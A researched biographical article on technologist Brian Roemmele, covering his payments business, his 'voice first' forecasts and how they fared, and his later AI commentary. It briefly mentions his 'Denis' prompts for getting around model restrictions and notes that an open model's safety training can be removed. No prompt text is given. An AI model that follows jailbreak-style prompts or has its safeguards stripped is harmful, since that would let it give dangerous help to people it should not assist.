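# Brian Roemmele: from payments and voice-first computing to AI commentary

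## Payments work and writing on Quora

Brian Roemmele is an American technologist, writer and speaker. By his own account, he spent three decades in card payments. He built a following on the question-and-answer website Quora. From the mid-2010s, he argued that speech would become the main way people give instructions to computers, an idea he named "voice first". His commentary, on the social network X and his own site, Read Multiplex, is now mainly about artificial intelligence (AI).

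Most public information about Roemmele's career comes from him, through podcast interviews and the short profiles that promoters publish with them. Three profiles appear on Clarity.fm, a service that sells phone calls with business advisers; in Coast to Coast AM's *Brian Roemmele*, a guest page for a late-night American radio program; and in Goodpods' *The Last Interface with Brian Roemmele* (2019), which accompanies an episode of the Voice in Canada podcast. They amount to one source, since all three open with the phrase "the consummate Renaissance man" and share a sentence about the "long, winding arc" of a career in payments, technology and the promotion of musicians. The Clarity.fm text also includes praise from an unnamed admirer writing as "I". Each profile describes him as a "scientist" but mentions no degree, laboratory or published paper, and none names a company he built or a musician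 he promoted. Outside evidence for parts of his payments years comes from a review site's page on the company he ran, a podcast's history of its own beginnings and a blog post by a payments consultant who read his work.

Roemmele gave his fullest account of how he came to payments to the technology journalist Rene Ritchie in January 2018, in iMore's *Siri needs to become a platform*. He grew up in central New Jersey, near Princeton, when Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was working on speech recognition. His friends' parents worked there, he said, and the children could go in and see the work, which started his interest in talking to computers. In high school he took university-level physics classes and expected to become a physicist. He soldered together a Sinclair ZX80, a cheap British home computer. He had no tape drive to save programs on, so he typed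 in a *Space Invaders* game from an imported magazine every time he wanted to play.

He also told Ritchie that he had made "the very first sound card for voice", an add-on with a speech synthesizer that he and others built in his garage. He said it was for "the Commodore 64 VIC-20", which combines the names of two separate home computers. He gave no product name or year and could not remember how many they sold. The story is plausible, since teenagers did build and sell hardware like this in the early 1980s, but his account is the only evidence for it and is not enough to establish that the card was the first.

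Roemmele began working on payments when a company asked him to write a point-of-sale program, the software a shop uses to ring up sales. He considered it "just a database", but the company wanted the program to accept credit cards, and he became fascinated with electronic payments. He then worked on them "on and off" for some thirty years. He said his work included merchant processing, banking, online payments and payments on tablets, and that he had advised many well-known payments companies, though he did not name any.

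### Merchant processing and 1st American Card Service

Merchant processing is the business of signing up shops to accept cards and passing their card payments to the banks. When a customer pays, the shop's terminal sends the card number and the amount to a processor, a company that handles the data for the shop's bank. The processor forwards the request to the card network, such as Visa, which forwards it to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the account and approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds. Money moves only after the shop submits its approved sales in a batch at the end of the day. The issuing bank then pays for them, minus a fee called interchange, and the network collects a smaller fee. The shop's bank, called the acquiring bank, puts the money in the shop's account and charges a markup, which it divides with the processor and whoever recruited the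 shop.

The recruiters are often independent resellers, and Roemmele ran one. According to the review page *1st American Card Service Overview*, he was chief executive of 1st American Card Service, a California company founded in 1986. It resold the services of a larger processor, Paysafe (formerly iPayment), and held the registrations that Visa and Mastercard require of resellers. A reseller also needs a bank to sponsor it in the card networks, and Westamerica Bancorporation sponsored 1st American.

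1st American advertised a price of interchange plus 0.20% plus $0.11. Under this kind of pricing, the merchant pays the issuing bank's fee, called interchange, at cost and the reseller's side adds a stated markup, so the merchant can see the two charges separately. The markup came to 31 cents on a $100 sale and 12 cents on a $5 sale, while interchange varied with the card. The company advertised month-to-month agreements with no fee for leaving early. It also sold Virtual Weblink, a link that merchants could place on a web page so that customers could pay through the company's system.

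The company seems to have closed, though the review page does not give the year. By 2020 its old web address forwarded to AcceptCards.org, and according to a later note on the review page, it had apparently gone out of business or no longer kept a website. The page does not identify Roemmele as the founder, so the 1986 date does not establish when he entered the trade. The date is consistent, however, with his statement in a December 2016 episode of the retail technology podcast Future Commerce, *Disruptors and the Defenders of the Status Quo*, that he had been dealing with small merchants for thirty years.

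By then Square had made it easier for new businesses to take cards. Previously, they had to arrange agreements with banks and card companies and answer questions about their finances, according to Business Insider's *Square's Credit Card Payments Are Great*. Square did this for them and supplied a small card reader that plugged into a phone. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded both Square and Twitter, told Mangalindan (2010), in *Twitter’s Dorsey*, that getting an ordinary merchant account took three to four weeks.

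In October 2010, Square charged 2.75% of each sale plus $0.15. The fee was $2.90 on a $100 sale and about 29 cents, or 5.75%, on a $5 sale. Dorsey put the average price of a cappuccino sold through Square at about $2.77, on which the fee was close to 23 cents, or more than 8%. PayPal's online card service charged more, at 2.9% plus $0.30, or about 45 cents on a $5 sale. The fixed charge made these fees a larger share of small sales, such as those at a coffee cart. When Starbucks later chose Square for its payments, Square was advertising a flat 2.75% per swipe, with no mention of a fixed charge. At that rate, the fee on a $5 sale was about 14 cents.

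Not everyone in the card business welcomed this. The slow application for a merchant account was partly a fraud check, and Aaron McPherson, an analyst at IDC Financial Insights, compared dropping it to dangling fresh meat in front of criminals. Dorsey answered that Square could check other things, such as the phone's location, so a $500 sale in a New York park at two in the morning would stand out. Roemmele's livelihood was directly at stake, because resellers earned their markup by getting shops through the paperwork that Square had taken over. When he commented on Square and its rivals, he was running a business in the same market.

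### Quora and the articles elsewhere

Roemmele came late to social media, apart from MySpace, which he used for music. Quora drew him in. One of the Future Commerce hosts introduced him as "a god on Quora", and Roemmele compared the site to the Library of Alexandria, whose burning, he said, began the Dark Ages. (Most historians say the library declined over centuries.) He valued first-hand knowledge from people he would otherwise never have met, such as a specialist in traffic signals whose answers taught him that most of New York's crosswalk buttons no longer did anything. Roemmele said the city had disconnected them in 1986 and left them in place because removing them would have cost millions of dollars.

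It is harder to establish how much he wrote on Quora and how many people read it. According to Goodpods, he was a Quora Top Writer, a badge the site gave to selected members each year, every year from 2013 to 2017. The same page calls him "The Modern Day Thomas Edison", so the claim deserves some caution, though a false one would have been easy to spot because the badge appeared on members' profiles. In 2013 a stranger recruited him from Quora to talk about payments on a podcast, which is better evidence of his standing.

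The profiles for Coast to Coast AM and Voice in Canada also list Forbes, Huffington Post, Newsweek, Slate, Business Insider, the Daily Mail, Inc and Gizmodo among the places where he shares his findings. The Clarity.fm profile lists only Medium, Quora, Twitter and his podcast. He may not have contributed directly to all the publications on the longer list, since some of them probably reprinted answers from Quora. *How Did Steve Jobs Thrive In A Technical Field*, for example, is a Quora answer by Brett Bilbrey, a retired Apple employee, that Forbes ran with a note saying where it had first appeared. HuffPost's *Quora* is a contributor page for Quora as a whole. A Future Commerce host called Roemmele's columns "syndicated", which is consistent with this explanation. But none of the profiles gives an article's title or date, so his appearances in Slate and Newsweek remain unconfirmed, and the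 Forbes and HuffPost pages show only that Quora answers were reprinted.

He also wrote about payments on the blogging site Medium, where one piece made a forecast about Apple Pay that can be checked against later events. Apple Pay, which stores a payment card on a phone, began in 2014. Much of the early comment was about tapping the phone at a till, and critics pointed out that a contactless card did the same job. In 2016 Apple extended the service to websites viewed in its Safari browser. Roemmele wrote that his early testing already confirmed that sites using it would lose significantly fewer customers at checkout. Shoppers who have to type in a card number, an expiry date and a security code have several chances to give up, and Apple Pay replaces that typing with a thumbprint.

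In *NFC isn’t the real reason for Apple Pay*, a blogger at the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion quoted the post's claim and described Roemmele as someone "who I always take very seriously about this kind of thing". The blogger agreed that paying inside apps and browsers mattered far more than tapping at tills, and admitted having wrongly predicted that Apple would leave NFC, the short-range radio used for tapping, out of the iPhone.

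Roemmele was right about the direction. By October 2024, Apple Pay was available at checkout on millions of websites and apps and had hundreds of millions of users in 78 markets, according to a16z's *The Story of Apple Pay with Jennifer Bailey* (2024), the description of an interview with the Apple executive in charge of it. Merchants probably would not have added it so widely if it drove buyers away. This evidence doesn't settle his narrower claim about abandoned purchases, because wide adoption doesn't measure how many shoppers complete a purchase, and the sentence that Consult Hyperion quoted contains no figure from his tests.

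He also criticized friction in older systems. He told Ritchie that online payment used to be "ancient" because buyers had to enter a security code and nobody trusted anybody, and he credited Amazon's One-Click patent with changing that. He said that Jeff Bezos had filed the patent "a decade ago" and that it had already expired. It had expired, but Amazon filed it in 1997, two decades before the interview, so the dates he gives in conversation are worth checking even when his point holds up.

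His years with shopkeepers also shaped his view of online advertising. He told Future Commerce that pay-per-click ads, which are sold by auction and charged by the click, had failed small merchants. He argued that the top position goes largely to the highest bidder, and that a bidder who has paid heavily for a visitor will pursue that person with tracking and email to earn the money back. Someone who has just replaced a broken air conditioner keeps seeing air conditioner ads. He said that small merchants' conversions, the share of visitors who buy, had "gone to the floor", but gave no numbers. He acknowledged that Google's auctions also weigh an ad's quality, but thought that money usually decided the outcome.

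All this writing was free, and it also advertised his advice. He said his rule was to give away at least five percent of what he knew and hope that companies would pay for some of the rest, though often they did not. He described discussing an idea with a start-up's founders, who thanked him, moved on and began doing it two years later.

### Around The Coin

Mike Townsend, the stranger who recruited him, had founded Zing Checkout, a point-of-sale app for the iPad, in 2012. According to Around The Coin's *Our Hosts*, Townsend sent a message on Quora in 2013 to Roemmele and another member, Faisal Khan, asking whether they would join a weekly podcast. For its first four years the show consisted of the three of them "philosophizing about the world and payments news", and the page mentions no guests from that period. Clarity.fm describes Around The Coin as Roemmele's "own podcast", which overstates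 his role, since the idea and the invitation were Townsend's.

The subjects were close to Roemmele's work. In one episode of Around The Coin, he and Townsend compared their experiences with Apple Pay, and the hosts also discussed a card reader that the craft marketplace Etsy had launched to compete with Square, and the companies that process payments in physical shops. Bitcoin and other digital currencies became a larger part of the show, and Goodpods calls it the "earliest crypto currency podcast", a claim absent from the podcast's own history.

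It is unclear when he left the podcast. In the December 2016 interview he still spoke of "my own show" and its other hosts. The original format ended in about 2017, after four years, but that may only be when guests began to appear. The Voice in Canada profile of February 2019 still included the podcast among his outlets. The hosts page now lists Townsend and Stephen Sargeant, a specialist in cryptocurrency compliance, and mentions Roemmele only in describing how the show began.

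## The voice-first argument and how its predictions fared

Roemmele told iMore in January 2018 that people would still type with "voice first" computing, but were "just going to do it less."

Some companies used "voice first" more narrowly than Roemmele. *The Voice First FAQ*, published by the voice technology company Witlingo, applies the term only to devices that people normally speak to before looking at or touching them, so Amazon's Echo speaker qualifies but an iPhone with Siri does not. Roemmele's definition covers speech to any computer, including a phone used through earphones, so smart speaker sales cannot settle whether he was right.

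*Web Semantics* (2018), HearingTracker and Goodpods all credit Roemmele with the term "voice first", but none gives a date or a first use, and the last two were introducing him as a podcast guest. By his own account, the existing phrase, "conversational commerce", took up too much of a 140-character tweet. (The analyst Dan Miller coined that phrase in 2011, according to reubenagada's *Dan Miller of Opus Research* (2018).) Roemmele was saying "voice first" by November 2016, when he recorded the Future Commerce interview, nine months before a Speech Technology headline about the "Voice-First Movement". But designers had been saying "mobile first" since about 2009, and several people could have swapped in "voice" independently. Roemmele helped to spread the phrase and may have been the first to use it, but nobody has shown that he was.

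The idea was older. In June 2012 eWeek's *Microsoft's 'Audible,' Apple's Siri Are the Future of UIs* reported that analysts already saw voice as the future of user interfaces. Roemmele dates his thinking to the 1980s and to a "Voice Manifesto" of more than 900 typewritten pages, the last of them from 1989. He said he "dusted off" the manuscript after the Echo appeared in 2014. He has not published it, so outsiders can't compare what he expected in 1989 with what happened.

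### Why he expected speech to win

Roemmele bases his argument for voice-first computing on how people think. He told iMore that anyone who types a sentence first hears it as a voice in the head and then transcribes it one letter at a time. In his view, people put up with this only because computers could not understand them. He told Future Commerce that if someone invented the computer today, nobody would think of putting the alphabet on little blocks and pounding on them.

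In Roemmele's view, a computer has to work out what the speaker wants as well as recognize the words. In his example, a person says "I'm hungry" in the kitchen. The assistant infers from the person's location, and from its own inability to cook, that the person wants a choice of restaurants, probably ones they have used before. Roemmele said he had identified 118 kinds of signal that an assistant could use to make such inferences.

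He argued that once computers can do this, people will have little use for search pages or apps. A search returns millions of results and leaves the person to sift them, which he said made up 90% of what he saw people do at a computer. He said he had followed people around to study this, but cited no published results. If someone asked an assistant for pizza, it would check who was at home, see from the calendar that two guests were vegans, find a place that delivered and suggest perhaps one option.

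Search advertising would then lose its audience. Roemmele thought people would not tolerate an assistant that interrupted a conversation to recite a tire advertisement, just as they would not tolerate it from a friend. The money would come instead from voice commerce, purchases made by speaking. When a customer asks for "paper towels" without naming a brand, the assistant chooses one, and he warned manufacturers that they would become "generic" without a voice strategy. He was also selling advice on such strategies, and said that only about 25 people in the world could give it.

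The business model was plausible. *Secrets of Siri*, Weber's history from the Computer History Museum, describes a similar plan at the start-up that created Siri. A hotel could pay the company a commission on each completed booking, far more than it would pay for an advertisement that might lead to one.

The claim about the inner voice is the weakest part of the argument. In a study published in 2008, the psychologists Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students beepers that went off at random and asked what had been in their minds at each beep. The students reported inner speech in about a quarter of the samples, and some reported none. People with little inner speech still write emails, so typing can't always be transcription of an inner voice. Roemmele could drop this premise and keep his conclusion, however, because people might choose speech over typing simply because it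 is faster.

Speaking is often faster than typing for giving instructions. In a 2016 experiment by researchers at Stanford University and the Chinese company Baidu, people entered English text on a phone about three times as fast by speaking as by typing. The computer's answers, however, take longer to hear than to read. Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at about 150, so a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds to read and 80 to hear. A reader can also skip ahead or compare two prices side by side. Roemmele partly conceded this by saying that images would still appear when people needed them.

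Speaking to a machine around other people is also awkward. Fortune's *How design can help voice interaction go big* (2012) observed that even extroverts tend to go quiet when handed a microphone, and Weber calls being overheard "a perpetual blemish on voice interface dreams". Roemmele's answer was earphones such as Apple's AirPods, which could privately warn their owner that a check was going to bounce. Earphones hide the reply, but people nearby still hear the question. He also suggested whispering, on which he said Apple held three patents, and typing where speech was out of place.

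The blogger denny, who listened to the iMore interview, raised another objection in *Siri and voice first*. Denny used Siri every day and agreed with much of what Roemmele said, but would buy by voice only to replace things like toilet paper, because other purchases meant looking at details. Denny also found that dictating took a different kind of thinking from typing. Many people work out what they mean by watching the sentence appear, and the speed of speech doesn't help them much.

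### Assistants and the case against Apple

Roemmele did not consider the voice assistants of 2016 real assistants. He told Future Commerce that Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant were question-and-answer systems, in which each exchange ended with the reply. In his view, a real assistant would hold a conversation, learn its owner's habits and act before being asked, for instance by waking the owner early because traffic was bad and a meeting was 45 minutes away. It would also send out "intelligence agents", programs that read websites as a person does, so companies would no longer need to provide APIs, the formal connections through which one program uses another.

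This distinction has held up well. Writing after ChatGPT's release, Weber draws a similar one between chatbots that converse fluently and a system that can coordinate many services to get a job done. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicked through ordinary websites for its user, much as Roemmele had described. But he was wrong that APIs would disappear, since AI companies have been building new kinds of connections for their agents.

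Roemmele complained that Apple had owned the beginnings of a real assistant and wasted them. Before Apple bought it, Siri was an independent iPhone app that could reserve a restaurant table, order flowers or call a taxi. Apple removed most of its connections to outside services and, in Roemmele's phrase, made Siri an "appendage" of the iPhone's operating system. He wanted Siri to be a platform instead, a "Siri OS" that would have its own development team, work on any device and let any outside developer extend it. He argued that Apple held back because it made its money from beautiful screens and did not want a future with fewer of them.

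Others saw the same weakness. According to O'Reilly's *What should Alexa do?*, the assistant on a phone opened an app and then dropped out, leaving the user with the touchscreen, whereas Alexa on the Echo stayed available while music played, a timer ran and a car was on its way. Weber agrees that Apple built only part of what Siri's founders had in mind, and cites a founder's recollection of Steve Jobs saying that people "won't have to tap and type all the time anymore". Citing only unnamed insiders, Roemmele went further and said that Jobs considered Siri more important than the iPhone, iPad and Mac combined.

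It is less clear that a bolder Apple would have succeeded. Three people from the Siri team founded Viv Labs in 2012 to continue the work. Roemmele called Viv the most powerful AI tool he had ever seen, and said that some "idiot" at Apple had let Samsung buy it in 2016. Weber notes that Samsung did not build the assistant the founders had imagined either. Amazon did open Alexa widely to outside developers, but Roemmele thought its method was a "dead end". Users had to call up each add-on by name, and the first developer to claim the word "pizza" kept it.

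Several of the details he gave iMore do not match the record. He said he saw Siri about two years before its release and three years before Apple bought the company, which would put the release and the purchase a year apart, but the app came out in February 2010 and Apple bought the company that April. He may well have seen an early version in 2007 or 2008, but he also said the visit was in the "early 2000s", before the company existed.

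In January 2018, Roemmele said that Amazon had 12,000 people working on Alexa alone. David Limp, who then ran Amazon's devices business, put the number at more than 5,000 in September 2017 and 10,000 in November 2018, so Roemmele's figure was too high, perhaps by half or more. He was right that the team was very large and growing quickly.

The third figure was that people aged about 8 to 17 dictated more than 60% of their text messages. Roemmele named no source, and said only that he thought Apple "may have released this officially". High Scalability's *How Apple Fumbled the Voice First Future* summarized the interview for software engineers and gave the claim as "Over 60% of text iMessages are composed using voice", omitting the age range and his doubt. Neither version is good evidence of how people write messages.

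### The forecasts after ten years

Roemmele made his most testable forecast in the Future Commerce interview, released in December 2016. He said that in ten years, half of a person's interaction with any computer would be by voice. The ten years end in December 2026. He did not say whether to count commands, minutes or finished tasks, and a direct test would need records of how people use all their devices.

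The number of people who use voice assistants still gives a rough upper limit on voice's share. The research firm eMarketer forecast that about 157 million Americans, a little under half the population, would use one at least monthly in 2026. Even if they did everything by speaking, and everyone else used computers as much as they did, voice would make up less than half of the total. The count may miss dictation and spoken conversations with chatbots, but these would have to be enormous to make up the difference. The prediction that voice would reach half has almost certainly failed by a wide margin.

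Others were also optimistic about voice. Steve Henn's *The next revolution is voice* (2016) appeared in the same month as Roemmele's forecast. Witlingo repeats a prediction, attributed to the measurement company ComScore, that half of all searches would be by voice in 2020. That number seems to come from a broader prediction by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, who said in 2014 that at least half of searches would use speech or images within five years.

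Investors still make the case for voice. GV, Google's venture capital arm, cites the more than 7 billion voice messages that WhatsApp users send each day as proof of demand. But people send those messages to each other, not to computers. WhatsApp carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, so speech accounts for only about 7% even of messages between people.

Chatbots are a better test of his reasoning than any of these counts. He had said that people typed only because computers could not understand what they meant. From late 2022, ChatGPT and its rivals could understand ordinary requests, and hundreds of millions of people began using them by typing. If he had been right, typing should then have fallen away, but it didn't, even though most of these systems also accept speech. This suggests that people also type because it is quiet and easy to correct.

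Voice commerce has done worse. In August 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those who tried it did not do it again. A year later, Binder, in *Amazon’s Hardware Announcements*, quoted Roemmele's estimate, based on "typical startup multiples", that the Echo and Alexa business would be worth about $500 billion as a separate company, more than half of Amazon's market value at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon had sold the speakers cheaply, hoping people would shop through them, but customers mostly used them to set timers and play music. In 2025 Amazon began replacing the old Alexa with Alexa+, which uses the kind of language model behind chatbots and is free to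 Prime members.

Search advertising grew, although Roemmele had expected assistants to destroy the advertising business. Google's revenue from search rose from about $70 billion in 2017 to more than $220 billion in 2025. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, a conversational assistant.

His forecast about apps is harder to judge. He told iMore that the world had reached "peak app", that the average person had downloaded fewer than three apps in the past year, and that within five years downloading an app would seem antiquated. In the autumn of 2019 he told Binder that "The idea of the app is already gone." The figure of three cannot be right as a worldwide average, because the tracking firm App Annie counted about 175 billion downloads in 2017, or roughly 50 per smartphone. Downloads did eventually peak, and estimates from another tracker, Appfigures, show them falling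 by about a fifth between 2020 and 2025 in the Apple and Google stores. But spending in apps reached about $156 billion in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 claim.

Roemmele's prediction about programming came closest to being right. In 2018 he said that software would soon be "built in real time, as somebody speaks", and that developers who wrote iPhone apps by hand would "freak out" when they realized it. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described working almost exactly like this, and called it "vibe coding". He spoke his requests to a coding program, accepted what it wrote and hardly touched the keyboard. Many people who could not program now make simple apps by describing them, though they usually type the description.

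He had the date and the method wrong. He insisted that Viv was "already doing" it in 2018, but by his own account Viv fitted existing operations into a routine and was "not actually building code". The ability to write new programs came from large language models, which he did not mention. But he was right about a large change that few commentators on voice assistants were discussing, and he saw that it threatened programmers' jobs.

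Apple's later troubles also support part of his critique. In June 2024 it announced a Siri that would use a person's messages and calendar and act inside apps, which is close to what he had asked for in 2018. It postponed the main features in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple, which had started with a lead of several years, announced that the new version would be based on a competitor's models, Google's Gemini.

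### Open microphones and the Last Interface

Roemmele worried about the technology he was promoting. An assistant that anticipates its owner's needs has to know the person better than a spouse does, and he told iMore that this meant an open microphone and video camera in front of everybody, all day. In a conversation with Future Commerce, he spent much of the second hour on the danger, warning that police or courts could demand the assistant's records, always for a reason that sounded good, and that an insurer could use them to penalize a customer for drinking. Anyone who objected would be asked "what do you have to hide?" He said he was helping to open "an ugly black hole" and felt responsible for it. He suggested keeping the data on a machine in the owner's home that the owner could unplug, an idea that later became central to his case for personal AI.

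In January 2019 he presented the most extreme version of his idea of an all-knowing assistant in a talk at the Alexa Conference, a meeting for people who built and marketed voice products. He called the talk "The Last Interface", also the title of a book he was writing, because he believed such an assistant would be the last way of using computers that people would ever need. He described two products in the talk.

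The Intelligence Amplifier would be a device with a camera and a microphone that accompanied a person from birth to death. According to Goodpods, it would record everything its owner saw, read, said and heard, use this archive to work out what the owner meant, and retrieve any part of it on request. Roemmele argued that people discard more than 99% of what reaches their senses, and that writing and computers had stored only fragments of the rest. The Wisdom Keeper would distill the archive into a stand-in for the person, for use when they were elsewhere and after they died.

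He responded to the privacy problem by saying that the device would have the highest security imaginable and never connect to the internet. But Voicebot's *Brian Roemmele Discusses The Last Interface and Intelligence Amplifier* (2019) says that it would also gather information anonymously and carry out tasks for its owner, and it is hard to see how it could do that without a connection. Even if the recordings stayed offline, a child's device would still record parents, classmates and doctors without their consent.

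Voicebot called the talk "easily the most controversial of the week" and reported that it left some people inspired, some confused and some skeptical. The idea of recording a whole life dates back at least to around 2001, when the Microsoft researcher Gordon Bell began storing his own papers, calls and photographs in a project called MyLifeBits. Other companies have since sold products that do part of this. Limitless made a pendant that recorded and summarized its wearer's conversations, and Meta bought the company in December 2025.

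Roemmele's own versions and the book seem not to have appeared. He was still discussing the idea in June 2023, when the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy interviewed him for a second time on the podcast Infinite Loops. The episode's title was *The Wisdom Keeper*, and the show notes list "Creating a wisdom keeper" among its topics.

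## Read Multiplex and the move to AI commentary

In June 2023, the host of Future Commerce's *AI Should Empower Your Workforce, Not Replace Them* introduced Roemmele as the founder and president of Multiplex. He had first used the name for an app and a magazine, which Coast to Coast AM describes as a way to keep up with technology, payments "and just about anything else". By the time of the interview, he also had a website, Read Multiplex, with a members' forum.

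In *ReadMultiplex.com Podcast*, Roemmele calls Read Multiplex an experiment and says he is not a professional writer. Some of the articles are free, and he also posts free material on X. The rest are for members, and he tells them their money supports the writers and does not buy a fixed number of posts. He set out to cover new technology of all kinds, but the articles he promoted between December 2025 and February 2026 were almost all about AI.

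In 2016 he told Future Commerce that he had been against Facebook and Twitter (now X), and had left his Twitter account idle until about 2015, when someone mentioned that people there were talking about him. His podcast is newer and had 17 episodes by early 2026. It had 13 subscribers and 126 plays on Castbox, one of many podcast apps. Those numbers are tiny, but they are a poor guide to his audience on X.

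Roemmele has also discussed AI at least three times on Coast to Coast AM, and on two of those nights he shared the show with guests who talked about UFOs. According to the program's summaries, he spoke about information overload and the loss of data on one show and "envisioned the positive future of AI" on another. The program's list has no dates, but the other guest on the third night was Scott C. Johnson, whose book about an impostor in Hollywood came out in June 2023, so that appearance was probably around then.

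### What he expected before ChatGPT

Roemmele told iMore in 2018 that he had originally expected computers to understand what people meant sometime between 2030 and 2050. He had no interest in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He said people want a machine to get work done, not to trick them.

In 2016 he said he was a bad programmer but had written several programs, some of which had been running for a year, that watched what he did on his devices and looked for patterns he had not noticed. He was also excited that IBM had brought Watson, its AI system, to the Raspberry Pi Zero, a $5 computer. He expected this to "spark a revolution", which did not happen. The Pi Zero only passed requests over the internet to IBM's servers.

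His broader expectation was more accurate. In 2018 he thought that "hard AI", a loose term for machine intelligence as general as a person's, would eventually shrink to a single chip. In March 2023 programmers got Meta's LLaMA language model to run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 4. Much better models now run on a good laptop, though the strongest still need data centers. He did not expect a singularity, a runaway increase in machine intelligence, but he did say that nobody would have job security.

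### Super prompts

By mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Roemmele was working mainly with large language models. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Their developers then train them further, using examples and ratings from people, to be helpful and to refuse some requests. To answer a question, a model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything in the conversation affects these probabilities, so the wording of a request matters.

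Roemmele argued that people who got dull answers had usually asked dull questions. He recommended "super prompts", long instructions that give the model a character and a story. In his debate prompt, which he had already posted on Twitter, the user tells the model it is Professor Johnson, a well-known expert on debating at Yale, and names a subject and two debaters, who can be invented or historical figures, such as Mao and Jefferson. Over 35 rounds, the professor must point out every logical fallacy and make the offender admit it. Each debater must defend a position to the end while accepting facts and logic from the other side. The model writes all three parts, and when it stops, the user types "continue".

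He said that some of these debates had gone on for days and let people see "the facts" without rhetoric or name-calling. That claims too much. The same model writes both arguments and judges them, so an error can appear unchallenged in both arguments and the verdict. Telling a model to catch fallacies also doesn't make it good at catching them.

Debate between models can help, however. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. The final answers were more accurate on arithmetic and factual questions. Roemmele's prompt fixes the two sides in advance, and nobody checks the result against a known answer. The professor role may not add much either. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on more than 2,000 factual questions and found that giving the model a role generally did not improve its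 accuracy.

Roemmele also believed that "power words", such as saying a task was vital, improved a model's answers. He said this annoyed AI engineers, who told him "It's just math", and he invited listeners to compare the outputs. A month later, Cheng Li and colleagues reported that adding phrases like "This is very important to my career" raised models' scores on many tasks. Roemmele was probably right about the models of 2023, at least for some tasks, but researchers at the Wharton School found in 2025 that threats and offers of tips made little overall difference to newer models.

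He was less reliable on numbers and history. He said GPT-4's context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, was perhaps 300 or 400 pages. The largest version then available took 32,768 tokens, or roughly 50 pages. He called his prompts for getting around a model's restrictions "Denis" prompts, after Denis Diderot, who he said was jailed and tortured for compiling the *Encyclopédie*. Diderot was not tortured. He spent about three months in prison in 1749 for other writings, two years before the first volume of the *Encyclopédie* appeared.

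In January 2026 Roemmele published a successor, Deep Truth Mode, which tells a model to look for suppressed evidence, make the best case for fringe ideas and demand falsifiable claims. He said it "resurrects raw, empirical realities from any AI model". Asking for the best case against a common view is sensible, but a prompt can't add evidence the model lacks, and a model told to look for suppression is likely to report some whether or not it happened.

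### Safety training and AI at home

Roemmele objected to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. He said companies were "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", because people are never completely safe and being challenged makes them creative. He also asked how a model could understand good without having seen bad.

A 2025 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues supports this last point. They trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on some 4chan text developed a clearer internal representation of toxic language, which made toxic output easier to suppress afterward.

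Roemmele's argument is much stronger for offensive speech than for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. A model needs to recognize insults to avoid producing them, but it can be useful to nearly everyone without information on how to make a pathogen. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from a model's training data. The model did about as well as before on other subjects, and people who later tried to train it on the missing material had difficulty.

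He was more cautious about privacy, and warned companies not to load information they cared about into a cloud service, where it would sit on someone else's computers. An open model avoids this because its developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computer memory can download them and run the model offline. Users can then keep their data on their own machines, and the developer can't withdraw their copy of the model or change how it behaves.

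But a user can also remove an open model's safety training, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone who keeps a diary on a home computer gains privacy at little risk to anyone, while strangers bear most of the risk from a model that could help someone make a weapon. The case for personal AI is therefore good for models of moderate ability and weakens as models become more dangerous.

Save Wisdom is Roemmele's project for recording what people have learned in life. A participant answers up to 1,000 questions aloud into an offline recorder. AI software transcribes the recordings, and the text becomes the basis for a personalized AI that the participant's family can consult. The project is a more modest version of his Intelligence Amplifier, since the participant chooses what to record.

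If each answer took five minutes, the full set would take 83 hours and contain about 750,000 words. Many models can't process that much text at once, so the software would probably have to search for the relevant passages before answering. Roemmele has published no test of whether the resulting AI resembles the person.

A similar experiment suggests that it might, in some respects. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Predicting survey answers is easier than giving the advice a grandmother would have given, but even a short interview evidently captures a good deal about a person.

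### The Zero-Human Company

In January 2026 Roemmele announced on X that a group of AI models wanted to restart a bankrupt company with no human employees. He had saved more than six terabytes of the company's scanned technical notes from the trash, and said the research in them was worth billions of dollars in today's money. He attached them to a 12-year-old MacBook and gave control of the machine to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Three models he had built, which ran locally, advised it. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, served as chief executive and held staff meetings every 15 minutes.

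Claude Code could download tools freely but needed permission to use paid services. By Roemmele's account, it installed hundreds of applications and asked for a debit card with $150 on it, while the local models worked on a plan for raising money. He did not name the company or its product. When the hosts of his own podcast guessed at them, he added a correction saying that both guesses were wrong and that it was "not a solar project". He promised to publish the whole workflow later.

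The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with his advice on privacy. Claude and Grok run on their developers' servers, so whatever they read from the archive had to leave his house.

Something like this had been tried before, though Roemmele believed it hadn't. In 2023, researchers in China built ChatDev, a simulated software company in which language models played the chief executive, programmers and testers and produced a finished program by talking to each other, usually within minutes. The researchers published ChatDev's code, so others could run it.

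Andon Labs, a start-up that first had AI run a vending machine, has gone further in the physical world. According to Fortune (2026), its AI agents run shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the resumes, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Customers can walk into these businesses, whereas Roemmele has described meetings, wages and a dismissal at his company but no product or customers. He also signs its research as "Chairman", so at least one human is involved.

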